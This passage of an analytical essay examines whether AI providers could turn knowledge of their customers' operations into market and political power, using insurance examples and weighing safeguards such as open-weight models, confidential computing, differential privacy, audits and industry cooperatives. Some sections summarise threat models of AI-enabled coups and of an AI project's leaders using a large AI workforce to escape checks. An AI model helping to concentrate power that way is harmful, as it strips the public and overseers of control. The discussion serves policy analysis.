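Political power is the ability to change what a government does. Lobbying budgets are weak evidence of it because companies may spend most when they are losing. A law that helped a few providers would be better evidence if voters and other industries opposed it and officials had planned something different before the providers intervened.

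Companies can also make rules for people without involving a government. Marciniak calls this private governance, and thinks it most threatens people's rights when four conditions occur together: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. By this test, a large insurer is fairly safe today. It can't see much of what its provider does, but it can hire another and take a dispute to arbitration. A policyholder whose claim an agent rejects is in a weaker position because she chose neither the provider nor the model, though she can still complain to the insurer or its regulator.

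### Knowing an industry compared with having the best model

In a hypothetical example, agents built on an ordinary model are worth $1 million a year to an insurer. Thorough knowledge of the insurance industry adds $200,000 to that value, and a much better model adds $800,000. Provider A knows the industry thoroughly but has three equally good rivals. Provider B competes with companies like A and has by far the best model, though it knows little about insurance.

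| | Value of its agents to the insurer | Value of the best alternative | Most it can charge above the alternative's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider A | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Provider B | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
| One company with both | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $800,000 |

B has more market power, even though its competitors know the industry better. It would lose this advantage only if industry knowledge were worth more than the better model. B's threat to cut off a customer is also more serious. If A cuts off an insurer, the insurer can move to an equally good rival, but if B does, the insurer has to run its claims on worse agents. B's model is also better for banks, hospitals and ministries, while A's knowledge is useful only in insurance.

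A does have some bargaining power over insurers that would find it costly to leave, and it could harm a particular insurer by misusing what it knows.

In the table, a company with both advantages can charge only $200,000 more than B. Having both has a larger effect on how long its power lasts. Suppose a rival matches B's model after nine months. By then adjusters have corrected B's agents thousands of times, and an insurer that leaves would lose much of the benefit of those corrections. B therefore keeps the customers its better model won, even after the model's lead has gone. This requires only learning within each customer, which the providers' contracts allow. Because the learning stays with that customer, it gives B no hold over new ones.

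Four premises lead from an advantage of this kind to political power.

### Leads in several industries add up

A provider that leads in insurance can use the same model, sales staff and data centres to enter banking and health care. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI labs to become "a horizontal layer of the economy" that sells to every company, and to take over as many individual industries as they can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the ten largest US firms already make up roughly 38% of the stock market's total value, twice their share in 2010.

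But knowledge of one industry does not by itself give a provider an advantage in others. Knowing when to skip a plumber's report does not help with approving a mortgage, and another provider may know banking better. Suppose four providers are equally likely to lead in each of ten industries, and a lead in one industry has no effect on the others. The chance that any one of them leads in six or more is only about 8%. Such a broad lead becomes likely if something helps the same company in every industry, such as a better model or office software that its customers already use. B could therefore plausibly lead in most industries, but A probably could not.

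Knowledge that connects industries is an exception. A provider that served builders, banks and insurers could learn that a builder was running out of money before the builder's insurer found out. The standard contracts would mostly prevent the provider from using this knowledge, but no company confined to one industry could have it.

### Dependent firms cannot refuse terms

Competition may leave firms little choice about using agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. An insurer whose rivals settle claims in an hour can't easily go back to taking two weeks. If it also can't leave its provider, it may have to accept a higher fee or give the provider wider rights over its data.

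However, an insurer that needs agents doesn't necessarily need a particular company's agents. In VentureBeat's surveys, many firms had recently replaced a model and most used more than one platform. Goldfarb expects developers to be less able to centralise power as long as several models compete. Customers have also successfully refused terms. For example, Anthropic dropped the data retention rule for its newest models after customers objected.

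Being able to choose between providers helps customers less when every provider wants the same terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their services to build competing models, so an insurer can't escape the restriction by switching from one to the other. It would have to use an open-weight model, which a large insurer could manage but a firm with no engineers probably couldn't. The premise therefore seems false for most large firms today and closer to true for small ones.

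### Profits and indispensability bring political influence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which economic concentration can become political. Companies in concentrated industries have more money for lobbying and more to gain from it. AI companies also increasingly influence what citizens read, because people use their systems to search for and summarise news. Finally, if AI makes education less rewarding, people may gradually invest less in skills that also help them take part in politics, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this effect an open question.

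A provider could lobby more effectively by using what it learns from its customers' operations. For example, a legislator drafting rules for automated claims needs to know how insurers handle claims. A provider that processes claims for a thousand insurers could explain this better than almost anyone, and could choose which facts to mention. There is no public example of a provider using customers' records this way, but companies in many industries gain influence by supplying information that officials lack.

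The evidence that money buys policy is weaker than people often assume. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that US policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. In 2017 Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in the same data that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the policies. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Walmart takes in more than $600 billion a year but does not control the American government. AI providers would also face insurers, banks and publishers with decades of lobbying experience.

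A provider would probably have more success on narrow questions that few voters follow, such as whether a contract can limit the provider's liability for an agent's mistakes. Those questions could matter a lot to its customers.

A company may gain more influence from being indispensable than from being rich. In 2008 the US government rescued large banks because it feared what their failure would do to everyone else. If most insurers, hospitals and payroll offices relied on one provider's agents, a government might hesitate to break up that provider or suspend its service. But indispensable companies can also attract closer supervision, as the banks did when Congress imposed much stricter rules on them two years after the rescue.

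### Governments depend on the same providers

Courts and regulators normally hold powerful companies to account, but they may come to rely on those companies' agents for their own work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that if one AI project gets far ahead of the rest, nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its systems properly, and the government and the military would both depend on a single supplier.

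Something similar has happened with satellites. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He had this power because Ukraine had no comparable service, and he did not need to know anything about how its army worked.

Governments, unlike insurers, can compel a provider to disclose records, fine it, restrict its exports or break it up. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic sued. The order was practical partly because the government had other suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic.

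The dispute is good evidence that a leading provider cannot simply dictate terms to the US government. It is less reassuring about concentrated power in general, because power could also become concentrated in the government. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to use advanced AI to stage a coup.

### What part customer knowledge plays in the wider debate

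Customer knowledge plays little or no part in much of the writing on AI and power. It matters most in the work of economists who study how information moves. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) argued that centralizing information makes it easier to centralize decision-making, which can lead to inequality and corruption. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's later model, AI makes local knowledge transferable, so headquarters can use it. However, their political argument begins once economic power is already concentrated, and would apply equally if a company had become dominant through better models or cheaper computing.

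Davidson and colleagues focus on what AI could do for the people who control it once it surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. If everybody had such systems, groups could keep each other in check, but the leaders of a project that got far ahead might have millions of expert AI workers and face no comparable opponent. Records of how insurers handle claims would add almost nothing to that advantage. Records from agents inside a ministry could be more useful to a plotter, since they might show who approves what and which systems are connected, but the AI's capabilities would still matter far more.

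Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over this work, people lose influence, even if nobody plots to take it from them and every system does what its owner asks.

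They also doubt that one institution would correct another. A government could tax AI companies and pay its citizens an income, for example, but it would then have economic leverage over people whose taxes it no longer needed. This argument does not involve customer knowledge, and power might pass to AI systems rather than to a company. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, saying they assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because a long pause would give voters and unions time to respond while employers still needed workers.

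Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. A state that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to educate its people, and they expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to neglect people in the same way. Their evidence shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but between 1971 and 2010 child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Most studies find that resource wealth generally makes governments less democratic, but some credible ones find no effect or one that depends heavily on circumstances.

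Of these arguments about political power, Drago and Laine's gives customer knowledge the clearest role. They expect local knowledge and private data to help small firms and individuals remain economically useful for longer, and they want people to protect both from the large AI labs. Losing that knowledge to a provider would speed up the loss of economic usefulness they fear. But they also think AI will eventually outperform people at most work, so keeping the knowledge would only delay that loss.

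### How much competition there is

The August VentureBeat survey gives a rough idea of concentration among agent platforms. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 33%, 24% and 11% of primary positions in the survey. If no other supplier was larger than Anthropic, the index was between about 1,800 and 2,100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By this measure the market is near or slightly over that threshold, though the survey is too noisy to be sure.

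Anthropic's finances suggest that it can survive a long contest. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and in the first half of the year took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Mowshowitz attributes the loss of about $80 billion shown in the filing to an accounting rule that made the company revalue certain notes when its own value rose.

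Anthropic also depends on its suppliers of computing, which gives them some power over it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few newcomers could promise such sums, which protects Anthropic from new competitors. But Anthropic has to keep selling to meet these commitments, so its large customers have some bargaining power.

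Open-weight models limit what any provider can charge for ordinary work. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold. At those rates, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $110 million in two years, when a new leading model would cost more than $6 billion. Few companies can afford to keep training leading models, but many can match them after a delay. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues put that delay at one or two years, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind. An insurer may not mind using a slightly older model to check invoices, but a government defending its networks against the newest model probably would.

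Market shares also leave out models that nobody can buy. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and some models go only to selected organisations, as Claude Mythos Preview did at first. At today's pace this gives a lab a modest lead over its customers, but that lead could become much larger if AI took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. At that speed, a lab that held back its models for three months would be more than two years ahead of its customers. Surveys might still show several providers competing for insurers' business while one of them had a far stronger system internally.

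### Who controls the providers

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company of their own. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Buyers of the public shares will therefore have little say in how the company is run.

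The founders and the trust can restrain each other somewhat, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic, because they can overrule the trust with the employees' votes. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' voting control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust would then have the stronger position.

Concentrated control is common among the other providers too. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but a much smaller share of the stock. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft and Salesforce, however, have no controlling shareholder.

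These arrangements determine who can use a provider's power, but not how much power it has. Ordinary shareholders would not necessarily protect an insurer any better than founders who can't be voted out, since shareholders might want the provider to charge locked-in customers more. Such founders are free to give up that profit, and Popular AI notes that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. But if the founders chose to charge more, an insurer would have nobody to appeal to within the provider.

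Employees are a further check, because they carry out the founders' decisions and can refuse or report them. Davidson and colleagues expect this check to weaken as AI takes over AI research, since a few executives could then direct a large AI workforce with hardly any human staff. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, this kind of automation is the company's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Secretly training a large model on insurers' traces would require many people to keep quiet today, but might require only one or two once research is automated.

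## Ways to keep the knowledge with the customer

An insurer cannot choose who controls its provider, but it can limit what the provider holds and make it easier to switch to another one. Regulators and industry groups can restrict what the provider does with whatever it still holds. An insurer that worries about lock-in needs different safeguards from one that fears its methods will reach its rivals.

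### Nadella's trust boundary

Satya Nadella proposed a "trust boundary" around a firm's data, traces, memory, evaluation sets and adapted model weights. PPC Land describes the five practices he recommends.

- Control. The firm writes private evaluation sets, owns its traces and memory, and may reuse what models produce from its own tasks.
- Capability. It trains or tunes models in a closed environment of its own.
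- Choice. It can keep working if it loses access to any one model.
- Cost. It keeps the software that coordinates its agents separate from the models, so it can use the cheapest model that does a task well.
- Compound. Its AI keeps improving from its own use. This is the result of the other four practices and not a separate safeguard.

Control and choice mainly reduce lock-in, the fourth step. Capability could keep material away from the provider entirely, but only if the provider can't reach the closed environment. Nadella places that environment inside the firm's "tenant", the part of a cloud service reserved for one customer. An insurer that moved its claims agents from OpenAI's platform to a tenant on Azure would move its exceptions from OpenAI's servers to Microsoft's. Microsoft also sells agents, and its Copilot assistant has extensive access to a company's email, files and chats, according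 to The Next Web. About half of the data chiefs in one 2024 survey had paused or restricted Copilot because of worries about their data.

The move can still help. If the cloud company runs the model itself and doesn't pass the prompts on, the lab that made the model never sees them. But the insurer then depends on Microsoft's promises instead of OpenAI's, so the boundary may only change who holds the knowledge. PPC Land points out that Nadella names no product or contract clause that would enforce the boundary. He also doesn't explain how a small firm without engineers could build such a boundary.

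### Keeping records and using several models

An insurer can keep its own copy of a year's traces, about a terabyte, for roughly $25 a month at common cloud prices. The copy makes leaving the provider easier, but the provider still has the original. Grading rules are easier to keep private. The insurer can mix old test claims with real ones and grade the results on its own computers, so the provider sees the claims but not the rules.

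Firms can also spread their work over several models. Nolan reported in July that a US government decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models had made some companies consider a second supplier. The data company Databricks runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to different models. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), the share of companies on this gateway that had used only one model provider fell from 64% in July 2026 to 28% by November 2. These figures overstate the change, because the count includes every provider a company has tried since July 20, even once.

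When a firm uses several models, each provider gets a smaller part of the record, but whoever operates the gateway can potentially see all of it. Databricks publishes statistics on spending and model choice from the traffic of thousands of companies. The statistics are aggregated and anonymous, but they show how much a gateway operator can learn about a market without selling the leading models itself. A firm can avoid exposing its record to an outside operator by running open-source gateway software on its own machines.

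### Open-weight models as a way out

A firm that runs an open-weight model and its agents on its own machines sends the provider nothing, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply to it. The model would be slightly out of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed ones. This means a closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

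The gap between open and closed models in business work depends on the task. On coding tasks from Databricks' own engineers, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but closed models took seven of the top ten places. Closed models have a clearer lead in professional work graded by experts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by 92 Elo points, so it should win about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate that lead.

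Open-weight models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed ones, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). But closed models also vary widely in price, so a firm that only wants to save money may not need an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 on Databricks' tasks at $0.05 per task, compared with $1.62 for Opus.

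Suppose the insurer's agents use two million tokens on each of 50,000 claims a year. At the average prices, it would pay $70,000 a year for closed models and $13,000 for open ones. The difference wouldn't pay for one engineer to maintain the system, so an insurer of this size would need another reason to run its own model, such as confidentiality.

Estimates of companies' use of open-weight models vary. These models processed 30.9% of the tokens that customers sent to models hosted by Databricks in early November, up from 7.3% in July, though their share had levelled off after September. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts them at 19% of companies' usage but only 4% of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but its two figures are consistent, since 19% of usage at the average prices works out at about 4% of spending. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight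 models amid AI cost crunches* that these models were still far from the norm in large companies, except in areas such as highly regulated industries.

None of these figures measures how many firms keep their knowledge in-house. A company that uses Kimi through Databricks still sends its prompts to Databricks. 观察者网 reports that in Menlo's survey, only 10% of AI developers trained models further on their own data, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. So the share of firms that run and adapt a model entirely on their own machines is probably very small.

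In a Mozilla survey, developers cited computing costs (27%), security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as difficulties of using open models more often than inadequate model quality (17%). Many American firms also hesitate to use Chinese models, which are usually the best open models available. The developers of those models could also stop publishing new versions, leaving the insurer with an ageing model.

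### Technical barriers to learning

The table shows what each measure prevents an outside provider from doing.

| Measure | Storing readable content | Training on content | Learning from telemetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Protected hardware | Prevents it if the verified software keeps no readable copy | Prevents it on the same condition | Does not prevent it |
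| Zero retention | Prevents it after the reply, if the provider keeps its promise | Mostly prevents it, on the same condition | Does not prevent it |
| Differential privacy | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it when applied only to usage statistics | Can hide one firm, but not the industry |
| Federated sharing | Prevents central storage | Prevents it at the centre, but not by recipients | Leaves some metadata visible |

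Protected hardware encrypts data even while the chip is processing it, so the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it has loaded, which the customer can check before sending anything. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that this protection slowed well-configured models by 1% to 3%, badly configured ones by 30% to 40%, and training by 10% to 13%. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services of this kind, and purely mathematical methods of computing on encrypted data are still too slow for interactive use.

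An insurer could rent protected hardware and run an open-weight model on it. Microsoft could then host the insurer's exceptions without being able to read them, which would go a long way towards solving the problem of a trust boundary on someone else's cloud. The insurer would still have to trust the chip maker and the software, because the signed record identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. In October 2025 other researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has.

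Zero retention needs no special hardware, but the customer can't verify that the platform keeps nothing. It also rules out storing memory on the platform, so the insurer would have to build its own memory store.

Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one unit of data. Adding or removing one unit can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of

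e^ε,

where a smaller ε means more privacy. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which analyses how people use AI to make images, ε is at most 0.04 and the unit is one conversation. Any single conversation therefore changes the odds by about 4%.

That is strong protection for a person who had one conversation, but not for a firm that had thousands. For k conversations the factor can reach e^(kε), which is about 55 for 100 conversations. For the insurer's 50,000 traces, the guarantee is meaningless. To protect its business customers, a provider would have to apply the guarantee to each firm as a whole rather than to each conversation.

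Even then, the provider could learn about the industry. To protect an insurer with 50,000 traces at an ε of 1, a standard method would change a count by about 50,000 on average. If the industry total were 50 million, that would be an error of only 0.1%. Differential privacy can therefore stop a provider from learning one firm's secrets through its statistics, but it is designed to let the provider learn what firms have in common.

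*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this guarantee to summaries of chatbot conversations like those Anthropic's Clio system produces. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also makes such a promise checkable. A user's device encrypts each upload and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. Protected hardware releases the keys only to those programs, and Google's analysts see only the noisy totals. Outsiders can inspect the code. The system does not yet prevent leaks through signals such as the timing and size of the data, and nobody outside Google can verify that it deletes uploads on schedule. Still, an agent platform that collected its telemetry this way would give customers much better evidence than a contract does.

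Federated sharing leaves knowledge where it is and lets agents request it. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a system in which each employee's AI memory stays on their own machine. One employee's agent can ask a colleague's agent for information through a relay that has access to who contacted whom but not to what they said. Sundaresan built a prototype for use inside one company, and it passed nine tests on invented data, but nobody has measured whether it helps real employees. The system also can't stop a recipient from copying an answer, which matters more if the two agents belong to competing insurers.

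### Audits, internal separation and limits on entry

Firms can't easily verify what happens inside a provider, so some safeguards need a regulator or many customers acting together. Independent audits make it riskier for a provider to break a promise not to train on customers' content. Inspectors could trace where the training data and test sets came from and check who opened which traces. They would need to check all the access records automatically, because a random 1% sample would have only about an 18% chance of including any of 20 improper ones.

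Audits would expose providers' secrets to outsiders and raise customers' fees. They could also give false comfort, because a provider can pass an audit of its training promises while still learning from telemetry and paid experts. An auditor may be reluctant to upset the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Internal separation acts on the fifth step by keeping the people who host customers' agents apart from those who develop competing products. In 2003 ten investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion over claims that their analysts had praised shares to win banking business, and they had to separate research from investment banking. Amazon's commitments on sellers' data are a weaker version of this. On an agent platform, separation would make faults harder to fix, because engineers who see agents misread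 an invoice need to tell the people who can fix the model. A workable rule might let them report the fault but not the customer's procedure, though staff will not always be able to tell the two apart. Senior executives would still oversee both teams.

Lawmakers could go further and ban providers from entering their customers' industries. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, largely to protect independent coal mines. Three years later, the Supreme Court allowed them to carry coal from companies in which they owned shares, which made the rule easy to avoid. An AI provider could likewise avoid such a ban by investing in a start-up instead of launching its own product.

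Such a ban would also have kept Claude Code off the market, and many programmers would have been worse off. The ban would do little to help the insurer, whose main worry is that its methods will reach its rivals.

### A legal duty of loyalty

The law could instead require a provider to put its customers' interests first when it handles their information, as a lawyer must. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies owe their users a duty of this kind. Such a duty could cover telemetry and other uses that a contract omits, so it would help with both the second and fifth steps.

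Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. Agent platforms have a further conflict because their customers compete with each other. If one insurer's correction would improve every other insurer's agents, the provider can't do what is best for all of them. A narrower duty not to use a firm's knowledge against that firm would be easier to apply, but courts would still have to decide whether helping the firm's rivals counts as acting against it. Large companies may also prefer to negotiate their own terms.

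### What small firms lose, and cooperatives as an alternative

Blocking cross-customer learning would hurt firms with little experience of their own. On the illustrative learning curve for insurance claims, agents that have learned from 1,000 insurers get 3% of claims wrong, while agents that have learned from one get 10%. For a small insurer with 2,000 claims a year, that is 140 extra errors, or $42,000 at $300 each. The number of extra errors could be higher, because the curve assumes that each insurer supplies 50,000 claims a year, far more than this one handles. But paid experts and public sources could replace part of what the agents would have learned from other insurers.

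Letting each firm decide whether to share seems fairer than a ban. But the firms with the best methods would probably refuse, so the provider would learn mostly from ordinary ones, which may be enough for many small insurers.

An industry cooperative could keep some of these benefits without giving them to a provider. Insurers would pool selected traces in an organisation they owned. The organisation would turn the traces into skills or a shared model and decide who could use the results. On the same curve, a pool of 100 insurers would reduce the error rate to 4%, most of the improvement from having 1,000. This would affect the third step, because a new provider could get the industry's know-how from the cooperative and compete with established providers.

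The large insurers would have to contribute more than they got back, and some would probably stay out. A cooperative could also help its members coordinate at their customers' expense, as the government said Agri Stats' reports did for meat processors. It would need limits similar to those in the Agri Stats settlement.

Members can also lose control of a pool. In 1971, insurers created the Insurance Services Office as a non-profit association to collect their loss records. It became a for-profit company in 1997, and its parent company, Verisk, sold shares to the public in 2009. Insurers now buy statistics based on their own records from a company that answers to its shareholders. A cooperative for agents' traces could forbid such a sale in its founding rules, but its members could still vote to change those rules if a buyer offered enough.
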